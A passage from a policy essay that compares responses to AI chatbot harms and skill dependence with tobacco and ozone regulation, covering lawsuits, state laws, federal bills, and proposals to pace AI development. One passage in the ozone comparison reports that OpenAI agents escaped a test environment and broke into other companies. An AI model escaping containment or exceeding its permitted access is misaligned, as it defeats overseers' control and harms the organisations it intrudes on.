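| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of her claims proceed; New York passes a law on companion chatbots | 15 |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI | 18 |
| October 2025 | California passes its law on companion chatbots | 20 |
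| January 2026 | Character.AI settles with Setzer's mother and other families; Kentucky sues the company | 23 |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | 28 |

California acted almost ten times as fast as the country did on cigarette warnings, which took 16 years. Kentucky's suit was the first by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It came 23 months after Setzer's death, while the first state suit against the tobacco industry came 44 years after the 1950 studies.

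These counts start from different kinds of event. The 1950 studies were strong evidence that smoking causes cancer in general, while Setzer's death was a single case, and nobody has established how often chatbots contribute to suicides. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defense that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had thought about suicide for years before using it. Legislators acted before researchers had settled such questions, which saved years but risked regulating the wrong thing.

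### What companies have to do

California's law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and must disclose that the chatbot is a machine if users might mistake it for a person. They must remind minors every three hours to take a break. Each year, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington.

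New York's law took effect in November 2025 and requires a similar crisis procedure. Companies must also remind all users, including adults, that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Seven other states have taken a similar approach to crises. Colorado also prohibits points or rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps gamblers at slot machines. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors off companion chatbots.

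Some governments outside the United States acted earlier or proposed more. In February 2023, a year before Setzer died, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm.

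China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI that imitates a human personality. The rules would bar companies from designing such products to replace human relationships or create dependence. Companies would also have to watch for users who were becoming addicted, intervene, and prompt anyone who had been talking for two hours to take a break. Of all these measures, the Chinese draft comes closest to treating dependence itself as the harm. But it addresses emotional dependence, not the loss of skills, such as when an accountant can no longer prepare accounts without AI.

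### Whether platform immunity covers chatbots

If someone posts a defamatory review on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not Facebook. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. A chatbot generates its own replies, so there may be no other person to sue.

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether Section 230 immunity applies to AI chatbots. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, finds that plaintiffs have relied on claims of defective design and negligence, which judges could consider without discussing Section 230. Judge Conway did not decide the defenses that treated Character.AI as a publisher. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* overstates the rulings when it reports that courts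 have rejected the immunity for chatbots.

The closest courts have come to such a ruling is a case about advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes how a court refused Meta Section 230 immunity because its AI had allegedly helped write fraudulent ads for penny stocks. The court later dismissed the suit because federal securities law overrode the claims. The Character.AI settlements gave families a result sooner than years of appeals would have, but they also ended the case most likely to produce a binding ruling.

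OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one. It makes this argument, among others, in asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If judges agree, plaintiffs will probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is harder than proving that something it sold was unsafe.

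Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. More than three months after Florida sued, a federal judge had only just sent the case back to the state court where it began, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, then asked for an order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

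### Why the response was faster

Tobacco companies could tell a jury that a smoker had chosen the risk, but that argument is much weaker when a chatbot company makes it against the parents of a 14-year-old. The evidence is also more vivid, because a chatbot's conversations can be read out in court, whereas no record shows which cigarettes gave a particular smoker cancer. Florida's complaint includes pages of quotations from ChatGPT.

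Internal documents surfaced sooner too. The tobacco companies kept most of theirs secret for about forty years. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, Reuters published details of a Meta policy that had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. A Senate investigation and a letter to technology companies from 44 attorneys general followed, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children*.

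Lawyers and legislators also had experience with social media to draw on. By the time Setzer's mother sued, plaintiffs had spent years arguing that the design of Instagram or Snapchat, rather than what users posted there, made it a defective product. Legislators had bills on children's online safety that they could extend to chatbots, and many regretted waiting so long to act on social media. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* describes child protection as one of the most prominent political forces now directed at AI.

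Companies can respond to a lawsuit before a court rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after Raine's parents sued. Florida complains that the controls work only if a family chooses to link a child's account to a parent's. Even with that limitation, OpenAI changed its product for millions of customers within weeks of a lawsuit, which tobacco companies never did.

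### How the social media cases have ended

Lawsuits over social media are a few years ahead of those over chatbots, so their results are the best guide to what the chatbot suits might achieve. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman after finding that Meta and Google had harmed her by deliberately making their products addictive. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for failing to protect children from predators (Claims Journal, 2026).

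A much larger result came that August, when Meta settled in the second week of a trial brought by state attorneys general. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its main rivals adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The guaranteed payments average about 0.6 percent per year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier called the sum "peanuts" and kept his state out of the deal.

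The changes to the product may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, and an independent auditor would check that Meta complies. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nightly block grows to nine hours. This condition is sensible because a company that limits use loses fewer customers if its competitors do the same.

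The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it, and it left thousands of suits by individuals and school districts unresolved. Meta has asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, citing Section 230. In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity, which let some 2,400 suits go forward, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will now have to fight long, expensive cases that a judge should have dismissed early.

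The states sued in 2023 and reached an agreement about three years later. But Instagram launched in 2010, so if the settlement takes effect, its limits will come about 16 years after the product's release.

### The case against hurrying

ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and warns legislators against reacting to a moral panic. It disputes the comparison with cigarettes because every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ and many are useful to children. It considers "addiction" an inaccurate word for chatbot use, much as Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues do. Bans would require every adult to prove their age, and would cut off lonely or distressed teenagers who may have nobody else to talk to at night. An early federal bill aimed at AI companions defined them so broadly that it would also have covered Siri. Companies that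 operate nationwide may also have to follow different rules in each state.

ITIF is probably right that warnings achieve little. It expects users to click through them as they do cookie notices. This counts against the laws in force in New York and California, since reminders are a large part of what they require. Warnings may even protect companies. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case partly because ChatGPT displayed disclaimers that its answers might be wrong.

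ITIF's defense of flattery is less convincing. It cites research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, even when the advice was bad, and treats this as a reason not to restrict flattery. But people can prefer a product that harms them, as smokers did with cigarettes containing nicotine. ITIF does not oppose all regulation. It supports crisis referrals, parental controls and more research, so its objection is mainly to how legislators are regulating chatbots.

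In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Calvert (2026) is skeptical of the "purported problems" in Florida's complaint. But Calvert expects the suit to matter even if Florida loses, because it gives other plaintiffs a model and legislators a list of things to ban. If so, a weak case could shape the law as much as a strong one, so plaintiffs and legislators have reason to check the complaint's evidence before copying it.

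### What Congress might do

Several federal bills had advanced by August 2026. In June, the House passed the KIDS Act, which would require online services to design their products to prevent certain harms to minors. A Senate committee had unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would require age checks and ban minors from AI companions. Another Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents control over children's accounts and order research on how chatbots affect children's social development.

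Any of these bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one, elected in November 2026. All three have had support from both parties, which improves their chances whichever party controls the next Congress. Senator Ted Cruz is an example of how far the politics has moved. He blocked a 2023 bill that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230 (Fortune, 2025), but in 2026 he was a sponsor of the CHATBOT Act.

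There is agreement that Congress should protect children, but not on how. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, wants companies to be legally responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, so that parents do not have to anticipate every danger. ITIF thinks such a duty is too vague and would encourage companies to withhold useful information about suicide or eating disorders. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to making 17-year-olds get a parent's permission to ask an AI assistant what they could freely look up in a library. A new federal law on children and chatbots looks plausible in 2027, but these disagreements make its contents hard to predict. None of the three bills is mainly about how adults use AI at work.

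### Adults' skills and institutions

Florida's suit is a partial exception to this focus on children and crises. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that users of ChatGPT "have lost critical thinking skills" and that heavy reliance may lead to "cognitive atrophy", in adults as well as children. Florida offers thin evidence for these claims, citing the essay-writing study of 54 adults, which did not establish any permanent change, and a survey in which office workers described their own mental effort. Most of the complaint is about violence, suicide and misleading advertising, and Florida could win on those grounds without the court deciding whether ChatGPT weakens anyone's abilities.

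Judges have begun to punish lawyers for failing to check AI output, though not for depending on AI. Florida's complaint mentions a California lawyer fined $10,000 and a New York lawyer fined $5,000 after they filed documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

A few states limit AI's role in some professions. Illinois and Nevada regulate its use in licensed mental health care, and Utah requires therapists to help develop and review mental health chatbots. Such rules could keep professionals practicing their skills, though legislators wrote them to protect patients. None of the laws, settlements or bills described here requires a hospital, firm or government office to show that it could still operate without AI.

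Lawsuits are poorly suited to AI dependence. An accountant who slowly loses the ability to prepare accounts cannot point to a date of injury, agreed to use the tool, and may have earned more because of it. A tax office that depends on AI also chose to buy it. Mississippi could sue the tobacco industry because it had hospital bills to show a court, but no state has a comparable bill for lost skills.

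The Turkish experiment, which showed that an ordinary chatbot can leave students worse at mathematics, appeared in July 2024. By December 2026, 29 months had passed, longer than New York or California took to pass their AI companion laws after Setzer's death. Neither law covers chatbots that do students' homework.

Nor does passing a law reduce dependence by itself. California's annual reports will count crisis referrals, which reveal nothing about what users can do unaided. In the year that the state's law took effect, the share of American adults using AI nearly every day more than doubled between March and August. Cigarette warnings appeared in 1966, but smoking did not fall to half its 1965 level until 2004, 38 years later. Suppose, generously, that California's law is the counterpart of those warnings for AI dependence as a whole, and that everything after it takes as long as it did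 for smoking. The correction would then last

(20 ÷ 12) + 38 ≈ 40 years

and end around 2064. Legislating almost ten times as fast would save only about 14 years, because most of the delay with smoking came after the first law. That is still well past the rough lock-in date for software, and close to the latest one for medicine.

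## What would shorten the correction

Passing laws sooner would leave most of tobacco's delay in place, so it is useful to compare tobacco with damage to the ozone layer, which governments addressed quickly from start to finish. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, in 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, 22 years after the prediction, whereas American smoking was only beginning its steady decline 22 years after the 1950 studies.

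Governments also acted on weaker evidence against CFCs than they had against tobacco. Molina and Rowland had only a hypothesis, while Doll and Hill had counted people with cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the measurements that firmly linked it to CFCs came out only around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

### What made the ozone treaty fast

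A handful of companies made most CFCs, so governments could deal with most of the supply by persuading or compelling them. The largest, the American chemical company DuPont, had a quarter of the market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) recounts that the leading chemical firms at first opposed a binding treaty, then supported one and helped to make it work.

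CFC producers came to support international rules partly because they had substitutes to sell. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers better markets. They also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. According to *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, the industry changed its mind only after it had found substitutes. The treaty's later experience with methyl bromide, a pesticide, supports this emphasis. Progress was much slower because strawberry growers and others had no replacement they considered affordable, and governments granted them exemptions for years.

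IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes a 1985 convention that provided for research and monitoring but disappointed many people because it contained no controls. Governments agreed to controls two years later, after the shock of discovering the ozone hole.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But it let governments speed up the timetable without ratifying each change, and within a few years they had agreed to a complete phase-out. The schedule for the remaining chemicals runs to 2040, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012).

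| What helped with CFCs | Does AI dependence have it? |
|---|---|
| Few producers | Partly. A few companies make the leading models, but anyone can run open-weight ones, and millions of organizations decide what to delegate. |
| Substitutes | For students, yes, in chatbots that tutor. For most office work the substitute is a person, who costs more. |
| A visible shock | Not yet. |
| Rules built to be tightened | Not yet, but legislators could write them. |

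The lack of a substitute is the most serious difference. People bought refrigerators to keep food cold, and refrigerators that used another gas instead of CFCs did that just as well. People buy AI to do work for them, and they lose the skill because they no longer do that work.

AI has already produced shocks, but they concern control of AI rather than dependence on it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). State lawmakers called recent incidents of this sort "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). These events may speed up laws on controlling AI, but they don't show what people can do without it. A comparable shock about dependence might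 be a week-long AI outage during which hospitals could not get their scans read.

### Getting evidence sooner

Without a shock, the evidence has to come from deliberate measurement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argues that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because they produce the missing evidence.

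They list 15 goals for such rules. Six could help to reveal dependence:

- Developers report periodically on how people use their systems and with what effects.
- Independent assessors examine the risks.
- The public can read the resulting documents, with sensitive parts removed.
- Courts can compare a company's documents with those of its peers.
- The law protects and rewards employees who report violations.
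- Developers report serious incidents promptly.

In February 2025, only one of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined, the European Union, required the periodic reports on use, and none provided for the comparison in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus since then, in American states and abroad, that developers of the most advanced models should publish safety frameworks. A company could fully meet that expectation without finding out whether its customers are losing skills. A report that helped detect such losses would give, for example, the share of students' mathematics conversations in which the student asked only for the answer.

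*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses tobacco as its main example of the harm secrecy does. Cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but when the government required a warning in 1966, they lobbied for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". They also fought a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Bommasani and colleagues believe that stronger warnings would have changed behavior more. That is doubtful, since the evidence for higher prices and smoking bans is much better. Their case for early disclosure is stronger, because officials stopped treating tobacco companies as partners once they could read the companies' files.

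Disclosure might achieve less with AI than with tobacco. Tobacco companies had findings to hide, whereas an AI company may never have tested what its users can do unaided, so a rule requiring it to publish its findings would also have to require the tests. Bommasani and colleagues add that independent experts need to verify what companies publish, and they caution that AI companies may not share the tobacco companies' motives.

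People who disagree about stricter laws can still agree on rules that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues criticize an earlier essay, also led by Bommasani, for demanding strong evidence before far-reaching regulation, and they object that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. Yet the California report also recommends evidence-generating rules.

Usage reports only measure how much people delegate, so to learn what people can still do, researchers need to follow the same people for years and test them without AI. A public agency could make this easier by choosing by lottery which of its offices get a new AI system first. Managers would lose little because every office would get it eventually, and the offices still waiting would serve as a comparison group. If the rollout took three years, researchers could compare the first and last offices for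 up to three years. The agency could also have some staff work without AI during randomly chosen weeks, which would test their remaining skill and give them practice.

The most urgent measurement is a baseline of how well people work without AI, because nobody will be able to measure today's skills in 2035. Professional bodies could test a sample of their members without AI now and repeat the test every few years. If testing cost $500 a person, testing 2,000 accountants would cost $1 million.

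Earlier research would not shorten the correction itself, but strong evidence in 2030 instead of 2040 would leave ten more years before lock-in.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

After the confirming studies of 1954, the United States took ten years to accept officially that smoking causes lung cancer. A legislature could shorten a similar delay by deciding in advance what result would be sufficient evidence and what action would follow.

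Suppose a licensing board tests 400 newly qualified radiologists each year without AI, and 80 percent pass in the first year. The law provides that if the pass rate falls 10 points below that level, trainees must read a fifth of their scans unaided. The typical chance difference between two such years (the standard error) is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, so a fall of 10 points would almost certainly be real. If the law set the trigger at 3 points, it would have about one chance in seven of going off when nothing had changed.

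Legislators can agree on a trigger of this kind before anyone knows who will have to change, and an industry can't reopen the whole question when the result arrives. But the industry can still attack the test, and training programs can teach to it. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds imperfect but necessary, and they want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

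Hardly any suitable measures exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposals for regulating advanced AI and finds that most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessing institutions they would need do not exist yet. LawAI, which studies AI and law, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they cannot wait for it to arrive. A national test of unaided skill would also take years to build, so work on it cannot wait either.

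Legislators can also set a rule to expire unless it is renewed. That makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, because a mistaken rule will lapse and legislators have to review the results before each renewal. But an industry can then end a rule just by blocking the renewal vote. If smoking restrictions had expired every five years, tobacco companies would have had a new chance to defeat them each time. An expiry date is therefore better for an experimental limit on AI use than for the testing program, which has to continue long enough to show a trend.

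A law with an expiry date can also delay a correction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bommasani and colleagues note that weaker federal rules also displaced stronger state measures on tobacco. A three-year delay matters much more in a ten-year correction than in a fifty-year one.

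Congress can move quickly at the start. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the part of that draft on overseeing advanced AI became a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks. But introducing a bill is the easy part, and this one addresses the risks of advanced models, not people's skills.

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for a gradual loss of skill, but a legislature could make them useful when the loss injures someone, for example by making a hospital liable if an AI outage left nobody able to read an urgent scan. The hospital's insurer would then have a reason to ask each year how many doctors there still read scans without AI. Requiring the hospital to keep records would also matter, because organizations might otherwise avoid keeping them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that written notes about dangers can help an opponent in court.

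Liability rules can also tighten automatically. In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Congressman Sam Liccardo describes a bill that would work this way. A federal center would identify the industry's best safety practices for each type of risk, and models that met them would be protected from state-law liability for that risk. The center would raise the standard as practices improved. This resembles the ozone treaty's adjustable timetable, but it would help with dependence only if the center treated lost skills as a risk.

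### Changing what the product does first

Laws and lawsuits don't by themselves change people's habits. Changing the product could be faster, because many users keep the default settings. A chatbot for students could ask for an attempt before it offers a solution. A radiology system could hide its opinion until the doctor records one.

The time lost depends on how often the product requires users to make a judgment without AI. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would lose much of the time AI saves if she had to judge every scan before seeing the AI's result. If the system withheld its result on one scan in ten, she would judge six a day unaided, or well over a thousand a year. Nobody has established how many she needs to stay competent, but researchers could find out through the trials that withhold AI.

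Some changes cost almost nothing. For example, Maier and colleagues used short notes to make people less likely to ask for complete answers. Users can avoid stronger measures by opening another chatbot, so a company is more likely to adopt such measures if its rivals must adopt them too.

A safer product can arrive long before people accept rules about using it. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959 and that the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them. A chatbot default could reach users much faster than a belt that came only with a new car, but users can resent it just as much and can often switch it off.

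### Keeping reversal cheap

Besides speeding up the correction, a society can postpone lock-in by making sure enough people can still do the work. Airlines have the longest experience of this. An American airline pilot who has not made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days must requalify before flying passengers. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that its data showed an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Later that year it required simulator training in which pilots fly manually at low speed, cope with unreliable speed readings and recover from a loss of control.

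In 2009, a plane crashed near Buffalo after its captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning, and 50 people died. Congress demanded better pilot training, and airlines had until 2019 to introduce the new exercises. The change took ten years even with a visible disaster, a strong regulator and a small, licensed profession.

The evidence that such rules preserve skill is weaker than their reputation suggests. No airline could serve as a control group, and flying became safer for many other reasons. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no good way to know how often pilots flew manually. Research also shows that automation weakens pilots' ability to diagnose problems more than their ability to handle the aircraft, which suggests that practice at the controls is not enough. Radiologists practicing without AI should likewise read the confusing scans on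 which an AI system might fail, not just a quota of easy ones.

Trained reserves and a steady intake of beginners would protect an office in a similar way. Take the invented tax office that kept 20 of its 100 caseworkers and saved $4.8 million a year in wages. Suppose it now does three things:

- It hires one beginner a year to replace the caseworker who retires, at a training cost of $144,000.
- It pays 30 former caseworkers to return for two weeks a year, at a total cost of about $69,000.
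- It trains 1.5 new reservists a year, on average, to replace those who drop out, at a cost of $216,000.

The total is about $430,000 a year, or 9 percent of the wages saved. After 15 years the office would have 50 capable people instead of 12, and it would need 50 beginners instead of 88. It could return to human casework in two years instead of four. Including the upkeep, the cost would be about $13.6 million, slightly more than the $12.7 million for an office that had made no preparations. The office would gain time and have staff who could check the AI in the meantime. As with retraining, a private firm with cheaper rivals would probably pay for this only if a rule required its rivals to do the same.

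### Slowing AI itself

Slowing the improvement of AI would also gain time. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). The signatories wanted the tools to be ready if slowing down ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In a response reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI at some point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of giving society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

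Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had signed the statement and soon went further. In September, he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He hoped for "an extra year or two" to make AI systems safer, and said society needed time for public deliberation. On November 30, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of development. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

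The most specific proposal is the limit on self-improvement, which would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

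In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that this is far too little. If AI that nobody can control is six model generations away, the voluntary waits add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. By contrast, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

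Washington has been slow to act. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described political intransigence in response to the September appeals, and VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

The legal waiting periods would also gain little time against dependence. A 90-day wait for each of six model generations would add 540 days, or about a year and a half. The wait restricts only the use of a model to develop other models, so a company could still sell it to law firms and hospitals. Even if AI stopped improving, organizations would keep handing work to the systems they already have, since many have barely begun to do so. Slowing AI makes more sense as protection against losing control of it, which is Amodei's main reason for slowing it.

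A delay could help where lock-in depends on abilities that AI does not yet have, such as running an entire claims department. But it would be useful only if someone used the time to test skills and train beginners. Anthropic used its six weeks partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which was sensible but did not increase the number of people who can work without AI.

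### Which stage matters most

The four stages of the smoking correction took 4, 10, 8 and 32 years. The next table shortens them one after another. All the new lengths except the last are assumptions, chosen to be ambitious but conceivable. The last is 14 years, which is about how long smoking would take to halve at its recent rate of decline, and about how long British doctors took to halve their smoking after the confirming study of 1954.

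| Change, added to those above | Evidence to confirmation | Confirmation to acceptance | Acceptance to steady decline | Steady decline to half | Total | Last stage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (smoking in the United States) | 4 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 54 | 59% |
| Researchers prepare confirming trials in advance | 2 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 52 | 62% |
| An agreed threshold settles what counts as proof | 2 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 44 | 73% |
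| Rules take effect soon after the threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 38 | 84% |
| Habits change as fast as the doctors' did | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 70% |

The change in habits takes up most of the time, and its share grows as research and lawmaking get faster. If the first three stages took no time, the correction would still last 32 years. Halving the time habits take to change would bring the total down to 38 years, the same result as cutting the first three stages from 22 years to 6.

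So defaults and training deserve at least as much attention as legislation. If the harm comes from how a chatbot answers, the company could change its product for everyone within months. The last stage might then take five years instead of 14, and the whole correction 11. That could work for students who copy answers. But a hospital whose doctors never learned to read scans without AI would still have to train new ones, which takes ten years or more, so its correction is unlikely to take less than 16 years. Continuing to train beginners therefore both postpones lock-in and shortens the last stage.

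The stages can overlap and affect one another, so adding up their lengths doesn't give a reliable total. A strong early rule could change habits while officials are still debating the evidence, but a clumsy one could provoke a backlash that lengthens every later stage.

### The case against acting early

Early action can deprive people of the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, slowing AI by a year would lead to many preventable deaths. This is a serious objection to a general slowdown, but a weak one to testing 2,000 accountants. It has some force against making doctors work unaided, because they may miss things the AI would have caught. Having them practice unaided on old scans with known results would avoid most of that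 risk.

Nobody has estimated the costs of acting and not acting on AI dependence, as economists did for climate change. Bommasani and colleagues cite a British government review that put the cost of cutting greenhouse gases at about 1 percent of the world's annual output and the cost of inaction at 5 to 20 percent. Without comparable figures for AI dependence, cheap measures are much easier to defend than expensive ones.

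A second objection is that early rules may rest on evidence that turns out to be wrong. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. The colonoscopy research gives his view some support, since a law based on the Polish study would have limited a useful tool because of a loss that the larger Norwegian study did not find.

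The ozone treaty also needed revision. Ton for ton, HFC-134a warms the climate much less than the CFCs it replaced, but it is still a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs. Waiting for a substitute without this warming effect would have prolonged CFC use for years. Rules on AI dependence will also contain mistakes, so being able to revise them matters more than getting the first version right.

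Casper and colleagues also respond to the fear that reporting requirements will lead to heavier regulation. They argue that if the reports persuade legislators to go further, the information will have served its purpose. This argument is convincing as long as the information is good. A badly designed skills test could lead legislators to protect abilities that nobody needs any more, such as adding up four thousand entries by hand.

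The third objection is Sacks's, that regulation protects the companies already in the lead. CFCs are an example, since DuPont expected to profit from the ban. But the ozone layer also benefited, so a company's gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad. The better test is whether a cheaper rule would achieve the same thing with less damage to competition. Bommasani and colleagues recommend avoiding burdens that favor established companies, and much of the work of reducing dependence need not fall on AI developers. Hospitals, tax offices and professional bodies would run the tests and train the beginners. The fixed costs could still hurt a two-doctor clinic more than a hospital chain, but if the law made large employers share their training programs, the clinic's doctors could take their unaided tests at the chain's expense.
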